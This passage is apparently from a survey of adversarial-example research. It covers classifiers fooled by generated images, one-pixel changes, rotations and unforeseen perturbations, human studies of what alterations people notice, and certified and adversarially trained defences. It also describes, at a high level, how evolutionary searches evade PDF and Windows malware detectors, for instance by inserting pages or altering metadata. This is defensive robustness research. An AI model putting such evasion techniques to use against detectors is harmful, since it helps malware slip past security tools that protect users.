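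Models that answer questions in words can decline to answer, but many don't. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports results for five openly available vision-language models that were given an explicit "unknown" option. Two of the models chose that option for about 80% of heavily noisy images, while the other three chose it for 3% or fewer. None of the five chose it when given no image at all. These inputs were not designed to fool the models, so even the two better results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to an attack.

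### New images that people can read

Song and colleagues avoided the problem of missing labels by searching for new images that people could still identify. They trained a generative model, which turns a chosen class and a list of random numbers, called a code, into an image. They then searched for codes whose images the target classifier would mislabel. To keep the images true to the chosen class, they also favoured those that a second classifier labelled correctly.

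Because the images had no labelled original nearby, the group had to pay people to label them. Five workers labelled each image, with an option for images that fitted no class, and the group used the majority label as the ground truth. As a check, workers also labelled ordinary handwritten digits, and the majority agreed with the known label 99.6% of the time.

The targets included two classifiers with certified defences, which mathematically guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the label of a given image. Under these guarantees, attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could succeed on no more than 35.0% of digits for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Song and colleagues made 10,000 new digits for each classifier, all of which it mislabelled. People assigned the intended label to 86.6% of the first set and 88.8% of the second. The guarantees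 still held, as the group acknowledged, but they didn't cover these new images.

The attack also worked against adversarially trained classifiers. People confirmed the intended label for 85.2% of the images that fooled the Mądry group's digit network, 84.2% of those that fooled a house-number classifier, and 91.1% of those that fooled a classifier that sorted faces by gender. The best published norm-ball attack on the digit network had succeeded on 10.4% of test images.

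For these percentages, Song and colleagues counted only images that had already fooled the classifier and measured the share that people labelled as intended. A success rate of 88.8% therefore describes how reliably the generator produced the intended class, not how often the classifier fails on new digits. The norm-ball figure is the share of ordinary images that an attack can turn into errors, so the two can't be compared directly. The experiment shows that many clear errors exist outside the ball and that a search can find them.

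A network of the same design, but without adversarial training, correctly labelled 95.1% of the images that had fooled Mądry's network and that people had confirmed, so the digits were not simply too ambiguous for any classifier. The images did look somewhat artificial. Workers shown one beside a real digit picked out the artificial one 77% to 78% of the time. They did so 88% to 93% of the time with images from a norm-ball attack whose limit the group had raised until that attack succeeded about as often.

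A classifier that rejects these images also fails at its task, because the digits are readable. Song and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence than fooling images are that adversarial examples don't need an original. But they are weaker evidence that adversarial examples can lie far from all known images, because the generator had learned from the real digits, including the test set, and its output may lie near some of them. The search didn't limit distance in pixel space, but it favoured codes close to a random starting code, to avoid finding the same image repeatedly.

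Later authors have used the term "unrestricted" more narrowly. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires an original image that the classifier labels correctly and an altered version that people label the same way but the classifier gets wrong. This excludes Song and colleagues' images, which have no original. People must also rate the altered images as no more modified-looking than real ones, within a small tolerance. An attacker who only needs people to read a digit correctly doesn't have to meet this last condition. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with 346 participants, and all six failed it because their alterations were noticeable.

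### Evolution that stays close to a photograph

Evolutionary search produced the fooling images, which are far from ordinary pictures, but it can also find adversarial examples that differ from a real photograph by one pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used it this way in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, allowing the pixel to change to any colour. Against three networks, the attack succeeded on between 22.6% and 35.2% of images from the standard CIFAR-10 test set. On another version of that test set, which contained blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures, the average was 68.36%. On ImageNet, it succeeded against AlexNet for 16.04% of the images.

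A one-pixel change alters at most three of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers, so the result is close to the original in L0. But the change's L2 size can reach 1.73, almost exactly the distance to the farthest corner of the usual L∞ ball, and its L∞ size can reach 1, about 32 times the usual limit. Most one-pixel changes could therefore fall outside the standard L∞ test, even though the rest of the image is untouched.

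Other attacks build closeness to the original image into the score or the rules of the search. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a search that changes five pixels and counts distortion in its score, which kept the average change to about 19 steps on the 256-level colour scale. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) applies evolutionary search to three vision-language models and limits how much the image may change.

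Both gradient-based and evolutionary searches can produce images close to a photograph or far from any. Nguyen's group also followed AlexNet's gradient from a nearly uniform image, the average of the ImageNet photographs with a little noise added. This produced mostly unrecognisable images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence. None of the group's searches started from a particular photograph or rewarded closeness to one.

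## Human studies of distance and meaning

Attacks that stay close to a photograph rely on the assumption that a small change preserves the picture's meaning. Only people can confirm this. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) used human judgments to examine whether the usual condition, D(x, x′) ≤ ε, is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. The condition is necessary if every image that people find similar to x lies within ε of x, and sufficient if people find every image within ε of x similar to it.

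If a small distance isn't necessary for two images to look alike, a test confined to the norm ball misses some attacks that people wouldn't notice. If it isn't sufficient, the ball contains images that show something different from the original, and the test counts a correct label for them as an error.

### Similar images that are far apart

To show that two images can look alike without being close in distance, Sharif and colleagues used two counterexamples from earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, in which a slight shift and rotation led a network to label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The pictures look almost unchanged to a person, but at least 3,010 of each image's 3,072 numbers changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a maximum of 1.

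The L0 figure means little by itself, but the L2 distance is more informative. It is more than 30 times the limit RobustBench uses for images of this size, and about as large as the distance between a photograph and random noise.

### Different images that are close together

To test sufficiency, the researchers ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in total. Each participant picked the best of ten labels for each of 25 images. In each study, one group saw unaltered images and another saw images from an ordinary attack, which tried only to fool a network. The rest saw images that the researchers had altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

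| Norm | Images | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Handwritten digits | 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, slightly fewer than the ordinary attack. For the colour pictures, a program searched for images that were as far from the original as the ordinary attack's but scored low on structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look.

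The digits behind the 3% figure were still readable, but participants read them as different digits from the originals. They rated their confidence in those answers at 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for unaltered digits. With the misleading colour pictures, confidence fell to about 3. Participants had to choose one of the ten labels even if they recognised nothing, so many of those pictures had probably lost their old meaning without gaining a new one.

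How widely these results apply depends on the distance limits. The L2 limit of 6 is 12 times RobustBench's, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times RobustBench's. The group chose 6 themselves because they found no published evidence on how large an L2 change people would overlook. They acknowledge that misleading people might be impossible under smaller limits. They also tested only two datasets and two networks.

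They argue that the ball contains images with other meanings, whether or not a typical attack finds them. They don't claim that earlier attacks had changed what images show. Ordinary attacks mostly didn't change the label, although the drop from 91% to 79% under L∞ was too large to be explained by chance.

Replacing the norm with structural similarity doesn't help much. The shifted horse scores only 0.36 out of 1 against its original. A photograph of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig with their faces swapped scores 0.95, higher than the same photograph with some random noise, which scores 0.87. Combining several measures doesn't automatically help either. If an image must pass every measure, a harmless shift is still excluded whenever one measure excludes it, and if passing any one is enough, a changed digit is still admitted whenever one measure admits it.

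### Answers that should have changed

An invariance-based adversarial example occurs when a digit changes but the classifier keeps its old answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple case in which a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white. It resists L∞ changes very well because rounding removes most of them. But rounding can also remove grey strokes that, to a person, turn a 1 into a 4. The classifier then receives the same input for both digits and has to give them the same label.

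The same five researchers extended this work a year later in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes a program that changes a digit's true label with as small an alteration as it can find. The program searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size, then alters the original to look more like that match. Its successful L0 images differed from their originals by about 26 pixels on average, and in one example changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

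The program didn't use any classifier. Forty people judged the results, each labelling 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An image counted as a success if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label. The program succeeded with 21% of its images at an L∞ limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand and succeeded with 26% and 88% at the same limits.

The reported success rate for the L0 images is 55%, which doesn't match the counts. Of the 100 images, 34 kept their old label and 18 produced no agreement, which leaves 48. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48, but its table also has 55%.

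Tramèr and colleagues then ran six classifiers on the successful images. An undefended network's labels matched the people's on 80% of the L0 images, while the three classifiers that best resisted ordinary L0 attacks matched on 27% to 47%. At the L∞ limit of 0.3, the undefended network matched on 33% of the images, and a network trained for that limit with the Mądry group's method matched on none.

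This comparison is uncertain, partly because only 21 images had succeeded at 0.3, so each accounts for nearly five percentage points. It also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, the baseline network agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L∞ images, which was no better than some of the defended classifiers.

The group got better evidence by training a series of networks of the same design for L∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often the network agreed with people about the altered digits. Even a network trained for a limit of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more.

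The group also tested a certified defence, whose designers had proved it would keep at least 87% accuracy on test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. This classifier gave the original digit's label to 96% of the program's 100 images at that limit, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images. It agreed with the people on 12% of the 50 images made by hand.

Those figures follow almost directly from the guarantee. People read 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones as new digits, so a classifier that never changed its answer would be right on the remaining 63% and 12%, respectively. The proof is correct, but under its definition of robustness the old label is still the right answer for images that now show another digit.

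### When the ball is too large

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem isn't peculiar to digits. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognisable member of another class:

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that truth(x + δ) is a different class from truth(x).

If ε is larger than ε*(x), a classifier that gives one label to the whole ball must be wrong about the nearest image of the other class. A smaller ε does not force this error, but the ball may then leave out images with the same label as x, like the shifted dog, and the classifier may get those wrong.

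A ball that is too large therefore forces the classifier to make errors, while one that is too small only fails to rule them out. On MNIST, a radius of 0.4 is already too large for some images. Goodfellow found two real images of different digits only 0.76 apart in L∞. Balls of radius 0.4 around them overlap, and no classifier can give both labels to an image in the overlap.

The conflict would disappear with a distance that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But anyone with such a distance could classify perfectly by storing one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest stored example. Conversely, a perfect classifier supplies such a distance, which is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for any other pair. Finding the right distance is thus as hard as solving the task, which is a good reason not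 to wait for a perfect one. Better distances are still possible, including ones learned from human judgments.

A classifier can ignore changes of meaning and still do well on ordinary tests. The group's explanation is that features agree more consistently in datasets than in the world. In a simplified version of their model, the sign of a feature a, which is +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label. Another feature, b, is +1 or −1, and in the dataset it nearly always has the same sign as a. A classifier that uses only b is accurate on this data and withstands any change smaller than 1. But changing a by slightly more than 0.5 can flip the true label without affecting the classifier's answer. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature like b, since it helps to predict an 8 there but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

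The group kept a distance limit in their definition of invariance-based examples because any ordinary mistake would otherwise qualify. If a classifier reads a 3 as an 8, for example, that 3 gets the same prediction as every correctly classified 8 but has a different true label. The limit is sensible for studying inputs within that distance, but the need for it suggests that invariance-based examples are not a separate kind of error.

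Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper illustrates this with an artificial task in which a classifier distinguishes points on an inner sphere from points on an outer sphere with the same centre. The classifier ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates but still made almost no mistakes on ordinary test points. The group could slide a point along the outer sphere until the classifier labelled it "inner". They could also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one while the classifier still classified it as "inner".

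They present these as different failures that need different attacks, but the attacks differ only in their starting points. Both end with a point on the outer sphere that the classifier labels "inner". An observer can recognise the error from the final point and its true label, without knowing any seed or distance.

The evidence for photographs is thinner. Jacobsen and colleagues show a picture in which a strawberry has replaced a tennis ball, at an L2 distance of 23.2, while a barely visible change to the same picture measures 24.3. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255, four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, made a cat look like a shower curtain. They expect the conflict to matter for photographs once networks can resist larger changes, but none of their examples fits within the limits in common use.

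### What people see in fooling images

People can read an altered digit, but it is less clear how they interpret the fooling images that Nguyen's group evolved without starting from a photograph. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked participants to guess the labels a machine had given to pictures. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 participants, using fooling images and several kinds of altered digits, photographs and objects. In the simplest experiment, people chose between the network's label for an evolved pattern and a label from another pattern, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

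For most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often participants agreed with the network on average.

| Images and choice of answers | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
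|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: pick one of 8 images to fit a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
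| Photographs with a small patch of noise: 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface: 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are many labels. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, everyone who matched the network at least twice counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as above chance by this method. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the patterns. They matched it about five times as often as chance would predict, so the patterns had some meaning for them, but they usually chose another label.

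Dujmović's group suspected that people were using simple features to eliminate unlikely answers. For example, the network labels one pattern "volcano", and the pattern contains a glowing orange curve. "Volcano" is a good guess if the alternatives are random objects, so the group replaced them with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. Over ten patterns with such competing labels, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. Other participants, who saw the same patterns with random alternatives, agreed 49.8% of the time.

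They had picked the competing labels to be difficult, but a network trained on ImageNet chose among 1,000 labels, including all of these, with more than 99% confidence.

The choice of image mattered as much. When the group replaced each pattern with one evolved for the same class that earlier participants had judged least like that class, agreement dropped below chance. Agreement was at chance for static evolved to fool a digit classifier and for new static the group made to fool two ImageNet networks. Patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks were no easier for people to interpret. Pairs of networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but when people chose among competing labels, a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time.

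A label can be wrong even when people and networks agree on it. Participants in the experiments had to choose a label, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that they would have recognised most of the images without a list of options. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it is one. A person who picks "volcano" for an orange curve may know that the picture does not show a volcano.

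One exception is an evolved pattern labelled "chainlink fence", which looks like a chain-link fence. The network is right about it, so it isn't an adversarial example, even though the same search produced it. At the other extreme, people tended to prefer a random label to the network's for 3 of the 48 patterns, and Zhou and Firestone consider these closest to the ideal of an adversarial example. That standard is too strict if the right answer may be that a picture shows nothing on the list. On either view, somebody has to look at each image to judge whether it is adversarial, because the search that produced it can't determine that.

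Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda from the best-known attack, which makes it a harder case for their view. They suggest that the changes may be too small for eyes or screens to resolve. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of eyesight can't be the main explanation for the gap between people and networks, because many attacks use changes that people see clearly and ignore.

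### Whether people notice an alteration

People can see that somebody has altered a picture and still read it correctly. Sharif's group measured only labels, and pointed out that airport staff looking for disguises need to know something else, namely whether a face looks suspicious. Fazlija and colleagues built this into their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, which requires an altered image x′ to satisfy

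|average rating of x′ − average rating of real images| ≤ Δ.

The ratings run from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real", and the group set Δ at 0.2. The condition compares altered images with real images from the same collection, and participants didn't see the original beside the altered version. An altered image could therefore be very far from its original and still meet the condition.

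Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real images and 50 images from one of six attacks, all of which their designers had presented as hard to notice. An attack passed only if the data showed that the gap between ratings of real and attacked images was no larger than 0.2. Failing to find a clear difference was not enough, since a small study can easily miss one.

| Typical effect of the attack | Success against the model | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, real images |
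|---|---|---|---|
| Greyish shifts in colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| Patches of new colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Strong colours across the image | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| Altered edges in the background | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| Sharper edges and a warped background | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| A new picture loosely based on the original | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

The attack that fooled the model least often had the smallest gap, 1.1 points, which is more than five times the tolerance. The attack with the highest success rate was the easiest to notice. These are average ratings, so they don't show what share of the altered images people noticed.

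The conditions favoured detection, because the instructions showed participants examples of altered pictures and told them to look for more. Someone scrolling past a photograph would probably notice less. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, which may also have forced them to make larger changes than an ordinary network would. Participants didn't name the objects in the pictures, so the study can't show how often the original label still applied. That matters most for the last attack in the table, which often drew the main object in an abstract style.

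Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether automatic measures of image quality could replace human participants. They combined eight measures into one ranking, which put the attack with the strong colours first, although people had rated its images as the most obviously altered. The most promising single measure, which compares each altered image with its original, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the human ratings.

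## Tests of defended models outside the norm ball

A distance can be useful in a defence even if it doesn't match human judgment. Training a classifier to resist changes within a limit might also make it harder to fool with larger changes, or with changes of another kind. Several groups have tested this by hardening classifiers against one set of allowed changes and attacking them with another.

### A distance for PDF files

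Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, measured distance in a file's structure instead of its features. The objects in a PDF form a tree, and the group counted how many of the main branches growing from its root differ between two files:

d(x, x′) = the number of main branches that are not identical in x and x′.

Their data had 42 possible main branches. Inserting any number of pages from a harmless document affects only one of them, so the distance is 1, but it can change up to 1,195 of the classifier's features. Altering a file's metadata is also a distance of 1 but changes at most four features, so no L0 limit could treat the two changes alike.

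The group trained neural networks on the same kind of yes-or-no features that Hidost uses. For each malicious training file, their method calculates an upper bound on the loss over all the feature lists that a permitted change could produce. Training lowers this bound along with the ordinary loss. After training, the same calculation can certify that no permitted change to a given file will get it past the classifier.

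Their main model covered deletions or insertions within any one branch. The group could certify it against such deletions for 99.68% of the test malware and against such insertions for 91.86%. For an undefended network, the figures were 90.25% and 0%.

They then dropped the limit and ran an improved version of Xu and colleagues' evolutionary search on 495 of the same seeds. The targets included the certified model, a network retrained on attacked files under the same distance but without certificates, and an ensemble that classifies several cut-down versions of each file. The search evaded every model in this table on every seed.

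| Model | Fewest features changed for any seed | Features changed for the hardest seed |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49 | 133 |
| Retrained on attacked files | 39 | 252 |
| Ensemble | 134 | 300 |
| Certified for one branch | 159 | 475 |

The certificates therefore made evasion harder without preventing it. The certified model required up to 21 times as many alterations as the others. The number of changed features matters little to a malware author, but a longer search takes more computing time. Even so, the search took between three days and two weeks per model on one desktop computer, or roughly 9 to 41 minutes per seed. Retraining without certificates made the hardest seed harder to disguise but the easiest one slightly easier.

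### Covering every insertion

Chen and colleagues also trained a model to keep rejecting a malicious file after insertions of any size, in any number of branches. Because each feature records whether something is present, this property means that switching features on can never help the attacker. It restricts the kind of change but not its size. They certified the property for 88.99% of the test malware.

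They compared this model with monotonic classifiers, whose design ensures that adding features never makes a file look more benign. The monotonic classifiers had the same property as this model for about 99% of the test malware. The original search was ineffective against both. In that search, deletions worked better than insertions, but some deletions destroyed the attack the file was meant to carry.

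The group then redesigned the search for each defence. One of the monotonic classifiers failed on every seed after at most ten feature changes, and on at least one seed after a single change. The model with the further property did much better, still detecting 44% of the seeds after three weeks. Chen and colleagues think the search had become stuck and could be improved, so that figure may fall. The monotonic classifier was robust to thousands of insertions but failed after a few changes of other kinds, so the kinds of change its guarantee covered mattered more than how large a change it allowed.

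An attacker can also start from a harmless document and put malicious content into it. The certificates apply to altered versions of malicious files, so the group tested 250 files made this way. Every tested model without the further property missed all 250. The monotonic classifier caught 48.8% of them, and the model certified for all insertions caught 50.8%, even though its training had covered only changes to malicious files.

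This protection increases false alarms. Of 2,698 harmless test files, the undefended network flagged about 2 as malicious, the model certified for one branch about 15, and the model with the further property about 51. As the set of permitted changes grows, it includes more files that resemble ordinary documents, and the classifier must label those malicious too. For a mail filter that receives mostly harmless files, a false alarm rate of nearly 2% could be a bigger problem than the evasions the protection prevents.

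### Feature lists and working files

In another test, Chen and colleagues altered the features directly, without producing a file. Their neural networks still detected only 0.62% of the malware on average. When the group converted the altered features back into PDFs and required the files to remain malicious, the average rose to 94.25%. Most of the apparent evasions therefore did not yield working malicious PDFs, at least with the group's method of conversion.

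The same mismatch could spoil a defence, if a classifier learns to resist changes to feature lists that have little to do with what attackers can do to files. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, compared the two kinds of hardening. In one version, an imagined attacker edited the feature list of a malicious file x₀ to minimise

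f(x) + λ × ‖x − x₀‖²,

where f is the classifier's score and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original in L2. In the other version, the attacker was Xu and colleagues' evolutionary search, working on real files. Both times, the group added the successful variants to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. They tested the results by running the evolutionary search on 100 new seeds.

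The tests targeted the original Hidost, a revised version with 961 features, and two versions of PDFRate. One PDFRate version uses its usual counts and measurements, and the other records only whether each value is zero. The table gives the share of seeds for which the search failed.

| Classifier | Undefended | Hardened on feature lists | Hardened on real files | Feature lists, with conserved features fixed |
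|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Hidost | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Revised Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate, usual values | 2% | 100% | 96% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no values | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

The 16% in the first row corrects an earlier result. Xu and colleagues had reported evading Hidost on every seed, but Tong and colleagues found a fault in the search program that made it evaluate the wrong feature lists. After they fixed the fault, the search still evaded Hidost on 84 of the 100 seeds.

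Hardening on feature lists was clearly worse than hardening on real files for both versions of Hidost, but not for PDFRate, so the same distance penalty can work well or badly depending on which features it applies to. PDFRate's yes-or-no version withstood the search on every seed without hardening, which surprised the researchers.

To improve the weaker cases, Tong and colleagues looked for conserved features, meaning features that an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malicious behaviour. An example is a part of the file's structure that holds the script carrying out the attack. They found eight among the original Hidost's 6,087 features, seven in the revised version and four in the yes-or-no PDFRate. They then repeated the hardening on feature lists with a single new rule, that the imagined attacker must leave these features alone:

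xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for every conserved feature i.

As the last column shows, this raised the original Hidost from 62% to 87% and the revised version from 70% to 100%. Without the rule, the imagined attacker can succeed by deleting the attack, so the classifier learns to flag lists that no working malware would produce. The rule builds a small part of the isolated machine's check into the feature space.

Conserved features aren't the ones that best separate malware from ordinary documents. When a standard statistical method was used to select eight features, only three of them were conserved. A classifier that used only the eight conserved features withstood the evolutionary search completely, but on ordinary files it missed 11% of malware and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless documents. The choice of conserved features also matters, since fixing only those related to scripts gave 100% robustness for the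 original Hidost but 53% for the revised version.

The same evolutionary search had both hardened and tested some of these classifiers, so their high scores might have been specific to it. Tong and colleagues checked with five other attacks. One used a neural network to choose which features to add, and it always defeated most of the classifiers hardened on evolved files but never those hardened on feature lists with conserved features fixed. That attack produced only feature lists, which may have favored the classifiers hardened on them, but the pattern was similar for attacks that used real files. One of these, written by the group, exploited a bug in the code that calculates PDFRate's features. The classifier hardened on evolved files withstood it 30% of the time, compared with 98% for the yes-or-no version hardened with conserved features fixed.

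This is good evidence for keeping some measure of distance in training. The imagined attacker is unrealistic, but it tries many kinds of change, whereas a real attack program repeats patterns that a classifier can learn. The evidence is harder to read as support for the norm ball, because Tong's group penalised distance without limiting it, and for Hidost the penalty gave satisfactory results only after they added a condition about what the file does.

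### Rotated and shifted pictures

Rotating or shifting an image is a simple way to leave the norm ball. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried 775 combinations of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled every version correctly.

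| Images | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Standard | 99.3% | 26.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Against L∞ changes | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| Handwritten digits | Against rotations and shifts | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against L∞ changes | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against rotations and shifts | 91.0% | 71.2% |

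Training inside the L∞ ball gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it made the digit network more vulnerable to shifts. With shifts alone, accuracy on digits was 89.8% for the standard network and 34.1% for the L∞-trained one, while rotations alone affected both about equally. Engstrom and colleagues call L∞ robustness and robustness to rotations and shifts "largely orthogonal", though the two seem to conflict for shifted digits.

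Rotating an image can push its corners out of the frame, which might explain some of the errors. The group therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole image visible, and a standard network still scored only 6.6%.

The usual gradient search for errors also worked poorly for rotations and shifts. When the group used it on the standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell only to 62.7%. Ten random tries per image lowered accuracy to 20.1%, and trying every combination lowered it to 2.8%. A tester who relied on gradient search could easily have concluded that the network was fairly robust.

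### Attacks that the defender did not expect

Rotation is only one alternative, and a defender who knows about it can train against it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark to measure how well a defence works against attacks that its designer didn't use in training. Its six attacks are warping, simulated fog, simulated snow, changes to an image's compressed form, patterned noise, and changes limited by the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixels.

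For each attack, the group ran a model at six strengths and calculated

100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack).

A score of 100 means that the model does as well as models trained against the attack being tested. The table shows the scores for models trained with increasingly wide L∞ balls on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. The limits are in steps on the 256-level colour scale.

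| L∞ limit in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a limit of 4, both scores rise, and the average against other attacks triples. Beyond 8, the model keeps improving or holds steady against L∞ attacks but gets worse against the rest. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model is overfitting to L∞ changes.

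The correlation between the two scores is not reported, but it can be calculated from the reported figures. It is 0.79 across 13 models (the undefended one, the six above and six trained against L2 changes). Most of that comes from the difference between models with little or no protection and models with a moderate amount. Among the six L∞-trained models alone, the correlation is 0.34. An L∞ score is therefore useful for identifying models with no defence but poor for ranking the defended ones, which is what people use leaderboards for.

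The best L2-trained model scored 79.6 against L∞ attacks, well below the 89.1 of the best L∞-trained model. Against the six other attacks, however, it scored 50.7, while the L∞-trained model scored 37.5. Training against both norms at once raised the score on those six attacks only to 50.9. By comparison, models trained directly for a given attack generally scored above 80 on it. Training on randomly altered images, without any attacker, also helped somewhat. One such method raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary images.

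Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later expanded the benchmark to eight main attacks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, in work that also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They compared networks of very different designs and reported plain accuracy, averaged over the attacks.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Average under unforeseen attacks |
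|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, trained against L∞ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large, a larger and more recent network than ResNet-50, failed on every image inside the ball but did nearly twice as well outside it as the L∞-trained ResNet-50. This result complicates the argument by Carlini and colleagues that failure inside the ball predicts failure against realistic attackers. Their claim still holds in absolute terms, because ConvNeXt-V2-large also got four out of five attacked images wrong outside the ball, but it gives no support for preferring the ResNet-50 for its better norm-ball score. Norm-ball training still helps within a single design, as the first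 two rows show, and the L∞-trained ViT-base did better than any other network in this table.

"Unforeseen" doesn't mean unlimited. Each attack A applies an effect to a photograph x, with settings δ such as the brightness of each snowflake, and the attacker may use only the images

A(x, δ) with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

The attacker is therefore still confined to a norm ball, but the ball limits the settings of the effect instead of the pixels. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a study with people to make sure that the effects, at the strength used, didn't change what the pictures show. The benchmark tests whether robustness under one distance carries over to several others. It includes no images made without a starting photograph, such as Nguyen's evolved patterns or Song's newly generated digits, so it can't be used to judge whether norm-ball training helps against them. Other researchers have trained models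 using distances meant to follow human perception, hoping to cover more of these effects at once.

### Training the attacker and the detector in turn

A defender can also leave distance out of training. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) did this for Windows malware in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. Their attack program learns by trial and reward which alterations help a file evade detection, and an altered file only has to behave like the original. In the adversarial training formula from Mądry's group, S is then the set of alterations that preserve behaviour, and ε does not appear.

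The group compared three ways to train a detector on each of three malware families. The first used ordinary files only. The second added a single batch of evasive variants and retrained once. The third ran for three to five rounds. In each round, the attack program produced new variants against the latest detector, and the group retrained the detector on all the variants so far. The table shows how often the attack program got new malicious files past each detector after training.

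| Malware family | Ordinary training | One round of retraining | Alternating training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of training barely helped the detector against DCRat. In each of three rounds, the attack program found evasive variants of all 155 training files it used, and the detector stopped it only after training on all 465. A defender who tested after the first or second round would have seen little sign that the method would work.

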